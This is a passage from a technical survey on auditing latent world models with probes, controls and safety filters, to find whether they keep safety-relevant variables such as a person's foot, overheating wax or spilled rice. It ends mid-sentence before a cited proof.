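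$$\mathcal L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|P(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state. A model could minimize this term alone by encoding every observation as the same list of numbers, which would be useless. The second term prevents this by pushing the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so that they have to vary. Maes and colleagues probed the resulting latent states and found physical quantities in them. But as *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out, terms like the second mostly control overall statistics such as variance, and latent states can vary a lot and still lack a particular variable.

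Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that an encoder can minimise the training loss while dropping variables that every controller needs. An unstable mode is a direction in which small deviations grow unless something corrects them, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. For linear systems, they show that a controller working from the latent state can stabilise the system only if the encoder keeps every unstable mode. They then construct systems in which both terms of the loss reach their minimum while the encoder drops all the unstable modes.

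Suppose a robot has a tilt that grows by 20% per step and a dangling cable whose swing halves every step, and neither affects the other. An encoder that records only the cable's swing can predict its next latent state perfectly, and rescaling the swing to a standard Gaussian satisfies the second term of the loss. This encoder omits the tilt, even though a tilt of 1 degree grows to 38 degrees in 20 steps. The loss therefore allows such an encoder, but the example doesn't show that training usually produces one.

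Their experiments had mixed results. They trained models on images of a cart and pole, then computed a feedback rule from a linear approximation of each model near the upright position. The rule failed in all ten trials with the standard recipe, but succeeded in all ten when they added a loss for reconstructing the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. Yet planners that searched over rollouts balanced the pole in 90 to 100% of trials even with the standard models, so those models must have kept some information about the tilt. On a simulated two-legged walker, the search planner needed the extra loss, covering 9.15 metres with it and less than 1 metre without it.

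Toso and colleagues also prove why action reconstruction helps. In a linear system with varied enough actions, a model that recovers the actions exactly must keep every direction in which those actions can move the state. The guarantee covers the robot's own tilt but not a person who moves independently of the robot.

Another danger is that the model mainly records things that barely change. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) argue, without proving it, that an encoder can achieve a low prediction error by recording static backgrounds, because they look the same from one moment to the next. Their evidence is that DINO-WM, a planner built on frozen image features, solved 80% of simple mazes, and that changing the background at test time cut this success rate by 10 to 40% in relative terms. DINO-WM was clearly sensitive to the background, but it must also have recorded other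 information to solve the mazes.

The paper's remedy places situations close together in latent space if the model predicts similar futures for them, and it removed almost all of the loss. One of the paper's tests also added coloured dots that moved around the maze without touching or affecting the agent, and counted it as a success if the planner ignored them. A pedestrian who always gets out of the way in time looks much like one of these dots, so the planner might ignore that pedestrian too.

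### A variable that nobody can predict or control

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) provides the closest laboratory analogue to the person in the corridor. Its images are 12 by 12 pixels, with a corner patch that is light or dark at random, independently at each step, and a background that changes in a regular way. The agent earns its reward by matching its action to the patch in one version, while the reward is unrelated to the patch in another. Pendharkar trained the same encoder on different objectives and used a linear probe to read the patch from the latent state, a task on which guessing scores 0.50.

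| What the training used | Reward depends on the patch | Reward ignores the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predicting the next latent state | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The same, and recovering the agent's actions | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Predicting the next latent state and the reward | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Increasing capacity from 16 latent numbers to 1,024 raised the score for latent prediction only from 0.51 to 0.56. Reward labels helped much more. The probe scored 0.77 with labels on 2% of the steps and 1.00 with labels on 5%.

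If the reward is for deliveries, the foot belongs in the right-hand column, where reward labels don't help the model keep a variable. Labels for injuries or near misses might help it keep the foot, as reward labels did for the patch, but Pendharkar did not test that. Tan and colleagues' result also suggests this could work, since their model picked up stiffness once it also had to predict touch.

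The experiment is limited evidence about people, because the patch flipped at random and a foot does not. In a related test, the latent predictor kept the patch perfectly once it stopped changing. But unpredictability can't fully explain why the patch was dropped, because a model that received the agent's actions dropped even a patch that those actions switched, which it could have predicted. Perhaps the regular background already provided all the predictable content that the training loss required.

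### When latent prediction does recover the world

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) reach a much more encouraging result with the same Gaussian term. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best encoder recovers all the variables of the world up to a rotation. A rotation mixes the variables but loses none, so a linear probe can still read out each one, whether or not it is relevant to a goal.

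The theorem assumes that the world has $N$ independent Gaussian variables, that the latent state has exactly $N$ numbers, and that each variable changes from one moment to the next in the same way:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's present and next values. The training loss is lower when the latent numbers have a higher correlation between their present and next values. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a purely quadratic function of the variable has a correlation of only $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and a purely cubic one 0.73. An encoder that used its second latent number for a nonlinear function of the robot's position, instead of for the person's position, would therefore have a higher loss than one that kept both positions.

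The argument depends on $\rho$ being the same for the robot's position and the person's. Suppose instead that it is 0.95 for the robot's position and 0.5 for the person's. The quadratic function of the robot's position then scores 0.90, far above the 0.5 for the person's position. If the second term of the loss requires only that the encoder's outputs be uncorrelated and have equal variance, an encoder that outputs two numbers achieves the lowest loss by using both for the robot's position.

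Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew joint angles from a Gaussian process that fitted the assumptions, the encoder recovered both with a score of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When they used consecutive frames from an arm pursuing goals, it recovered one joint with a score of 0.71 and the other not at all (−0.03). With frames eight steps apart, both scores rose to about 0.8. The goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

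In another experiment, the encoder had too few numbers to represent a world of eight variables. It recovered as many variables as it had room for and lost most of the rest, rather than blurring all eight equally. Which variables are kept in such a case is still an open question. It is the important question for an audit, because a real corridor may well contain more variables than the latent state has room for.

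This also explains why the recovery theorem doesn't contradict the proof about unstable modes, which LeCun also co-authored. In that proof, the latent state has fewer dimensions than the system has variables, and an unstable system left to itself never settles into the steady distribution that the theorem requires.

Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, rather than by recording a system pursuing its goals. A robot that explored this way in a corridor with people in it would eventually hit someone.

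## Reading variables from the latent state with probes

The training objective doesn't specify which variables a model keeps, so an auditor has to look for them in the trained model, usually with probes. Probes are easy to train, but their scores are harder to interpret.

### Training and scoring a probe

The auditor first freezes the world model, because adjusting its weights during the test can create the variable being tested for. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with networks that had failed to learn to predict simulations of a supernova. After the whole network was retrained to output the gas's internal energy, its average error on new simulations was 18%, which could be mistaken for evidence that it had already learned the physics. A nonlinear probe on the frozen network had an error of 126%.

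Next, the auditor records labelled episodes that the world model did not see in training and divides them into three groups: one to fit the probe, one to calibrate it and one to score it. Each episode has to stay within one group. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if frame 501 is in the first group and frame 502 in the third, the probe can score well because it was fitted to a near-copy. If the same five colleagues walk through every episode, it is safer to divide the recordings by person as well.

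For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a foot is in the robot's path, a linear probe outputs a probability:

$$q(z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in the latent state, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For a position or a speed, the probe outputs the weighted sum itself. A small nonlinear probe adds one or two hidden layers. Both kinds are worth training. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the latent state encodes the variable nonlinearly, and the predictor, which is also nonlinear, may still be able to use it.

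Even a linear probe can overfit. V-JEPA 2 produces about 360,000 numbers per frame, so a linear probe on all of them has enough weights to fit almost any labels for a few thousand frames, including random ones. The auditor can penalise large weights or average over the grid cells before fitting the probe, though averaging may remove information about small features such as a foot.

Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of the frames given a probability of 30% contain the hazard. A common method multiplies the weighted sum by one number and adds another, choosing both to fit the second group of episodes. The score then comes from the third group.

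### Why accuracy misleads for rare hazards

If a foot is in the robot's path in 10% of frames, a rule that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate without using the latent state at all. A better measure is the mutual information between the hazard label $Y$ and the latent state $Z$, which is the average number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It is rarely possible to compute this exactly for a large latent state, but a probe gives a lower bound:

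$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(Y\mid Z)\big]$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before looking at the latent state, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. CE is the probe's cross-entropy, which is high if the probe often gives a low probability to what happened. It can't be lower than $H(Y\mid Z)$, and it rises as the probe's probabilities get further from the correct ones, so a poor probe only lowers the bound.

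If 10% of frames contain a hazard, the hazard label has entropy $H(Y) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.469$ bits. Suppose a calibrated probe gives a fifth of the frames a 31% chance of a hazard and the rest a 4.75% chance. Its cross-entropy is 0.40 bits, so the latent state removes at least 0.07 bits, or about 15% of the uncertainty. But the probe never puts the chance of a hazard above 50%, so if the auditor converts its output to yes or no at that threshold, it labels every frame "safe" and is 90% accurate, the same as the rule that ignores the latent state.

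The bound is only useful if the probe is calibrated. If the probe sorted the frames into the same two groups but gave them probabilities of 90% and 1%, its cross-entropy would be 0.73 bits. The bound would then be negative, which is uninformative because mutual information is never below zero.

Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, however rare the hazard is. The AUC doesn't show how many alarms would be false, though. Suppose hazards occur in 1% of frames, and a probe catches 80% of them while raising an alarm on 10% of safe frames. In 1,000 frames it catches 8 of the 10 hazards and raises 99 false alarms.

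Counting frames can also overstate the evidence, because a hundred hazardous frames may come from only two encounters. An auditor estimating the uncertainty of a score should therefore resample whole episodes rather than individual frames.

### Controls

Comparing a probe on the latent states with a probe on the raw pixels of the same frames shows whether the encoder has made the variable easier to read. If everyone in the recordings wore a yellow vest, a linear probe could find people by adding up yellow pixels. A high score on the latent states would then not be evidence that the model had learned anything about people.

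A second comparison applies the probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Random layers can preserve much of their input, so a flexible probe may recover the variable from their output. If the probe does no better on the trained model, training has not made the variable easier for it to recover.

Shuffling the labels before fitting the probe should reduce its held-out score to chance. If it doesn't, information is leaking from the training episodes to the test episodes, or there is a bug in the scoring. This control can't detect shortcuts, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and the shortcut too.

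Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder test for probes of language models. Their probes read each word's part of speech from ELMo's representations. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word, and what it memorises also works on held-out sentences. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was barely more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but memorised the control labels much better, at 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

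Limiting the probe's capacity raised selectivity. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the nonlinear probe still scored 97.2%, and its control score fell to 80.6%. Weight penalties and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not do so reliably.

In the corridor data, the equivalent of a word might be the corridor. If some corridors are busier than others, a probe can predict people by recognising the place. The control task gives each corridor a random label. A probe can also use time within an episode as a shortcut if people usually appear halfway through. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real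 labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. An auditor could likewise shuffle labels among frames from the same step of different episodes.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as inconclusive. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a representation can contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the latent state records which corridor the robot is in, a probe can easily learn random corridor labels from it, so its success on the control task is little evidence of how it found the people. Testing the probe on corridors it has never seen is a more direct way to find out.

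These controls do not show whether a probe detects people or things that look like people. To test this, the auditor needs decoys, such as a person-sized box or a coat on a stand. If a probe trained on people and empty corridors responds to 95% of people, 2% of empty corridors and 90% of boxes, it is detecting large upright objects. The latent state might still distinguish people from boxes, because the probe was not trained to separate them. The auditor should therefore train a second probe on people and boxes matched for position, size and movement. The recordings should also include the robot braking with nobody there. Otherwise, if the latent state contains the robot's speed, a probe may identify people from the operator's braking.

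### When a network has learned a variable

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn some of these controls into a definition. They use "world model" for a representation of the present state, and leave the effects of actions for future work. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $o(w)$ the observation of it and $E$ the encoder. Let $\varphi(w)$ be a simple description of the world, such as the distance of the foot from the wall. The latent state contains a model of that description if a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, recovers it:

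$$g\big(E(o(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

In practice the two sides need only be approximately equal. The model counts as learned if no equally simple function recovers $\varphi(w)$ from the raw observations. It is emergent if no such function recovers $\varphi(w)$ from the network's output either, which excludes a network trained to report the foot's distance. The model is causal if some aspect of the output varies predictably with it.

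Raw observations can contain more information than one might expect. Li and colleagues cite Floris Takens's theorem that $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a system of $n$ variables. The raw baseline therefore has to receive the same frames as the encoder.

A safety audit doesn't need every condition to hold. If a linear probe can read the foot's position equally well from the pixels and the latent state, the model hasn't learned the position in this sense, but the planner can still use it.

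### Two models of Atari games

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied several of these controls to two world models trained on the games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, starting from noise and gradually removing it. Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game, read the true positions from the game's memory and trained linear and nonlinear probes on each layer. In each of five rounds, Zhang trained the probes on four fifths of the frames and tested them on the remaining fifth. For Breakout, the table gives the best layer's $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

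| Probe and its input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

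In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes read the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

Neither model learned the paddle's position or the score by Li and colleagues' definition, because a probe can read both from the raw pixels. The ball's position meets the definition, but the baselines are easy to beat. A negative $R^2$ means that a probe did worse than guessing the average every time, which suggests that these probes overfitted. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, more than the 8,000 frames in each training set, so a probe with a stronger weight penalty might have found the ball in the pixels too. Zhang also doesn't say whether frames from the same episode stayed in the same split.

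The results by layer show why an auditor should use both linear and nonlinear probes. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear one scored 0.91. With only a linear probe, that layer would have seemed not to encode the ball's position.

Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses what the probes found. The test shifts a hidden state $h$ by an amount $\alpha$ along the direction $\hat w$ given by the probe's weights:

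$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w$$

Zhang measured the change in the predicted next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of this change was 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

I don't think this correlation shows that the directions are special. A larger shift in any direction that affects the output will usually change the predictions more. For small shifts, the divergence is approximately

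$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\; \hat w^\top F\, \hat w$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the hidden state. The choice of direction affects only the constant that multiplies $\alpha^2$. If the shifts are evenly spread from zero to some maximum, the correlation between their sizes and their squares is $\sqrt{15}/4 \approx 0.97$, whatever the constant. A random direction could therefore give the same correlation as the ball's.

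The size of the effect depends on the direction, so it could be more informative. At a shift of 40, the divergence was about 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. But the same shift might correspond to moving the paddle across the screen and the ball by a pixel. A stronger test would compare the ball's direction with many random ones along which the hidden states vary by a similar amount. It would also check that the ball in the predicted image moves as far as the probe implies. (Testing whether forecasts depend on a variable is the subject of a later section.)

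In another test, Zhang replaced IRIS's tokens one at a time with zero, an average or a random token. In all three cases, the token for the area with the score and some of the bricks mattered most, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. The predictions clearly depend on that area, but the test can't separate the variables within it.

### Positions, angles and velocities

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They compared it with DINO-WM and with PLDM, another model that learns from pixels by predicting latent states. The table gives the correlation between the probe's output and the true value, first for a linear probe and then for a nonlinear one.

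| Variable | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| Block's position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |

Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, so it can make a probe look better than it is. A probe that places every foot half a metre too far to the left could still have a perfect correlation. DINO-WM has the highest linear correlation for the agent's position, but its mean squared error is 1.888, compared with 0.052 for LeWorldModel.

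LeWorldModel did less well on a task with a robot arm and a cube. A linear probe read the position of the arm's tip with a correlation of 0.991, but only 0.095 for the speed of the joints and 0.124 for the tip's rotation. Nonlinear probes raised these to 0.386 and 0.213. The low score for speed is expected, because LeWorldModel's encoder takes one frame at a time and a single frame doesn't show speed. The predictor receives several latent states in a row on this task, so an auditor should give the probe the same sequence.

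A good probe score doesn't guarantee good planning. In Two-Room, where an agent has to go through a door to reach a target, linear probes read the agent's position with a correlation of 0.996 from both LeWorldModel and PLDM, but 0.824 from DINO-WM. Yet DINO-WM was the best planner of the three. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie et al., 2026) reports that DINO-WM reached the target in 100% of trials, PLDM in 97% and LeWorldModel in 84%.

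In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined this gap in DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards without reconstructing images. They trained each model on three simple control tasks, once from images and once from the true physical state. They then recorded 1,000 new episodes per task, trained nonlinear probes on 80% of them and tested the probes on the rest.

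They express each error as a percentage of the error of a control model trained on shuffled targets. (*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) subtracts a similar ratio from 1, so higher is better.) All the models share one control, which receives the true physical state rather than the latent state. The control therefore provides a common scale but doesn't test how much a probe could memorise from a particular latent state. Errors were mostly between 0 and 7% for positions and between 3 and 22% for velocities, and models trained from images had much higher velocity errors than those trained from the physical state.

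In the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, cutting the input of LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 from three frames to one raised the velocity error from about 10% to 130%, worse than the control. Supplying the true velocities during encoding reduced the error to 1–2%.

They also measured the accuracy of each model's rollouts by comparing the predicted latent state with the encoding of what actually happened. For TD-MPC2 trained from images of the cart and pole, the $R^2$ after ten steps was only 0.30. With the true velocities, it rose to 0.81, but the reward barely changed. In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and rollout accuracy were not correlated.

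TD-MPC2 can do well with poor rollouts because it also has components trained on the reward to estimate values and suggest actions. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these components and planned with the predicted states alone, the image-trained model's reward fell sharply on two of the three tasks. Components trained on a delivery reward could similarly compensate for errors that delay parcels, but that training would not teach them to compensate for errors about a foot that doesn't affect the reward.

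A further experiment shows that probes of encoded observations can miss errors in a world model's predictions. The planner used the true simulator as its world model and the true physical state as its latent state. When the researchers added noise to the simulator's predictions, the planner's reward fell, but the probes still scored a perfect 1 because they read the variables from the present state, which the noise did not affect.

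### People and hazards

These experiments concern balls, blocks, poles and robot arms. Studies that probe world models for people or harm are much rarer, although the wax and rice experiments described later come closer. Even in driving, where people matter most, much of the work tests other variables. *Drive-HWM* (2026), for example, probes a frozen driving model for the car's own future motion and for the consistency of movement in the scene. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026) measures the content of representations learned from simulated vehicle trajectories and warns against treating such measurements as safety certificates.

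*LSRE* (2025) goes beyond physical quantities by estimating "semantic" risk from a driving model's latent space. It transfers risk judgements from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. This makes it practical to label many more frames, but a probe trained on these labels will also learn the labelling model's mistakes. An auditor would need a set of human-labelled frames to measure those mistakes.

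In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the one the corridor needs. They trained a world model on simulated driving, using V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder, and trained a probe to detect hazards from the encoder's latent states. They then tested the probe on 5,095 clips that began without a hazard, looking up to 2.5 seconds ahead. The probe had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79 on encodings of the actual future frames, depending on how far ahead they looked, and 0.70 to 0.74 on the world model's predictions of those frames.

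The same probe had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.68 on the first frame alone, before any hazard had appeared. Some of this performance may come from early signs, such as a car starting to turn, and some from the setting, since a busy junction is more dangerous than an empty road. The predictions add some information beyond the first frame, so the model does forecast some hazards, but much of the score can be achieved without forecasting. A single score for hazards also can't show whether the latent state distinguishes a pedestrian from a parked van. To find out, an auditor would have to label the two separately and test them at matched positions and speeds.

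## Finding where a safety variable is lost

When a probe fails to find the foot, the auditor doesn't know what to repair. The camera may never have captured the foot, or the encoder may have dropped it. A model may also detect a collision once it has happened but fail to predict it, which is a fault in the forecast. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something safety-relevant went wrong, and count later errors as consequences. The stages run in sequence, so later stages pass on and amplify an early error, as Hansen and Wang (2026) point out in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*.

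An auditor can apply this rule by trying to read the same label at three points, using the same episodes.

| Raw observations | Latent state | Predicted latent state | Where to look | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Sensors | Another sensor, more caution |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Encoder | Retrain it or add a second encoder |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Predictor, or a cause that no sensor registers | Retrain the predictor, or as for sensors |

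The recovery reference is the accuracy that a model trained to recover the safety variable can reach from the raw observations. When only the forecast fails, the auditor needs a second reference, a model trained to predict the later label from the raw observations and the planned actions. If that model fails too, retraining the predictor probably won't help.

For a yes-or-no label $Y$, observations $O$ and a latent state $Z$ computed from them, the accounting is exact:

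$$H(Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid O) + I(Y;O\mid Z)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the hazard that remains given the sensor data, and the second is the information about the hazard that the encoder discarded. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar split for the error in recovering a robot's actions. In practice, both terms are estimated with trained networks, so a weak reference network makes the sensors look less informative than they are.

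### When the sensors never had it

Tan and colleagues could attribute the loss of stiffness to their encoder because a network trained on the raw data had recovered it. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, also found that probes could not recover stiffness from a latent state, but networks trained on the raw data failed too. The simulated objects had three degrees of stiffness, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Networks given the full-resolution images scored 33 to 33.5%, and those given the motion and deformation of every particle scored 28.5 to 39.5%. A network given the material constants themselves scored 100%, so it could do the task when its input specified stiffness. The pushes were apparently too weak and brief to reveal stiffness.

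Subramanian also copied the simulator's state, applied two different pushes to the copies and compared the images one step later. The particles always moved differently, but 41.5% of the image pairs were identical, and a predictor can't learn a difference that its training images never contained. But even among the 579 pairs with the most visible differences, changing the push typically altered the prediction by only 0.5% as much as it altered the encoded outcome in one training run, and 2.2% in another, measured as a squared distance. This system loses the effects of actions in both the images and the predictor, so an auditor who repairs one should run the tests again.

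Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied the same problem on a physical robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, which also contains the hot-plate simulation. They use the term "estimation gap" for cases where the latent state does not show whether the robot is currently violating a safety constraint.

A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72 °C. It carried a colour camera, which gives only rough clues such as melted patches, and an infrared camera, which registers temperature. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 episodes in which a human operator moved the pan up and down, and labelled frames as overheated from the infrared image. They trained one world model on colour images alone and one on both kinds. Linear probes on the encoded images gave these scores, where normalised mutual information is the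 share of the uncertainty about overheating that the encoding removes:

| Encoded image | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |

Accuracy alone would make the colour camera look adequate. The test set was small, since the researchers set aside 40 episodes for the probes and used only a tenth of them for scoring.

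The probes read the encoder's output, so a low score could also mean that the encoder dropped a visible sign of overheating. That is less likely here than usual because the loss for classifying frames as safe or unsafe trained the whole world model, including the encoder, which pushed it to keep such signs.

Kim and colleagues then gave each model a safety filter, a component that checks every proposed action and switches to a backup policy when it predicts trouble. The robot's normal policy was to leave the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

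The colour-only filter took over when the wax was at about 69 °C on average, if we convert infrared brightness to temperature in proportion, but its backup policy usually left the pan where it was. Reacting too late was therefore not its only problem. The backup policy may not have learned to prefer lifting the pan because lifting looked as dangerous as waiting in the world model rollouts used to train it. In 15% of rollouts, the colour-only model predicted overheating where there was none, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one example, it did so while the arm was lifting the pan.

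The simplest repair is to leave the infrared camera on the robot. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that needs the camera only during training, where the model learns to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from colour images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The probe's score did not improve, at 0.15, because the new training target adds no information beyond what a colour image contains. But the rollouts' F1 score, which combines missed and false alarms and is 1 when perfect, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 with both cameras. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether a better latent state or better dynamics caused this improvement. The model may have learned that lifting cools the wax, which is useful even if the robot can't tell how hot the wax is.

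The drawback was extra caution. The filter stepped in at about 67 °C on average, compared with 71 °C for the robot with both cameras, and its intervention temperature varied almost three times as much. Because it had learned to lift the pan but not when, it often acted earlier than necessary.

### When the failure shows only afterwards

A prediction gap is a model's failure to foresee a violation that it recognises once it has happened. In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five visible grains counted as a spill. They trained two world models using 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. One model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper.

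In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill chance below 20% for more than half of the action chunks (short sequences of 16 actions) that went on to cause a spill, while the model with touch made this mistake once. The camera-only model would still pass an audit that used only the camera probe, which scored 0.962 in normalised mutual information because spilled rice is easy to see.

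An average over all rollouts would also have hidden the problem. The camera-only model scored 0.988 on the combined measure of missed and false alarms, and the model with touch scored 0.991. The difference was clear only in cases where the two models disagreed. In those cases, the touch model was right about three times as often.

Kim and colleagues left this world model unchanged and made the filter more cautious by conformal calibration, a way of choosing a threshold from past failures. They took 50 trials that ended in a spill and noted, for each one, the highest spill probability that the model had predicted for the chunk responsible. They wanted the filter to let through at most 12% of such chunks. With $n$ past failures and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the noted probabilities, where

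$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor = \lfloor 0.12 \times 51 \rfloor = 6$$

The filter blocks any chunk whose predicted spill probability reaches this threshold. If a new spill is the same kind of event as the 50 old ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the sixth smallest old value, and so gets past the filter, is therefore at most 6 in 51, or 11.8%. This bound holds however poor the model's predictions are, but it requires new spills to resemble the old ones statistically. That may stop being true if the robot gets a different bottle or pouring policy.

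The threshold came out at 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. Kim and colleagues then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Share of trials in which the robot poured | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both filters spilled at close to the intended rate. The camera-only filter achieved this by blocking almost everything, including 82% of the harmless pours.

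The camera can't see rice in an opaque bottle, so that prediction gap began with the sensors. Other gaps begin in the predictor. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball and tested V-JEPA 2's original video predictor, rather than the version that plans robot actions. For at least 3.5 seconds after the box closed, a linear probe on the encoder could tell whether there was a ball inside, with a score of 0.91 to 1.00. When the box opened after half a second, the same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs, and after longer delays it found the ball in none of them.

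A new probe, fitted to the predictor's outputs, could still separate these scenes from ones without a ball in the box. The outputs therefore still contained some information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses. A planner that compares predictions with encoded images might fail to detect the ball. Both the encoder's probe and a new one are worth trying when auditing a forecast.

Because the encoder had kept the information about the ball, Xie and Alanwar retrained only the predictor. After 3,000 training steps on rendered boxes, its predictions for a moving box matched a scene with the ball inside 100% of the time, up from at most 5%. The retrained predictor also tended to keep predicting a hidden ball when later frames showed it was gone.

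The same repair failed on videos of real hands closing over a digitally added coin, because the encoder lost the coin. A probe for the coin scored 0.75 to 0.89 while the palm was open, but only 0.56 to 0.59 once the hand had closed. Training only the predictor made it predict a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin had disappeared before the hand closed. When Xie and Alanwar also trained the encoder, the model correctly separated the two cases in eight test clips. However, its accuracy on a separate test of intuitive physics, where guessing gives 50%, fell to 27% and 31% in two training runs.

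### What no filter can recover

Once an encoder has dropped a variable, a better filter on the latent state can't bring it back. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the latent state that the sensors and encoder produce when the world is in state $x$. The fibre of a latent state $z$ is the set of all world states that lead to it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(z) = \{x : \Phi(x) = z\}$$

In the corridor, one fibre might contain a state $x$ with a clear floor and a state $x'$ with a foot on it. Let $r$ be any filter that decides from the latent state and the proposed action $a$. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove its limits in two lines:

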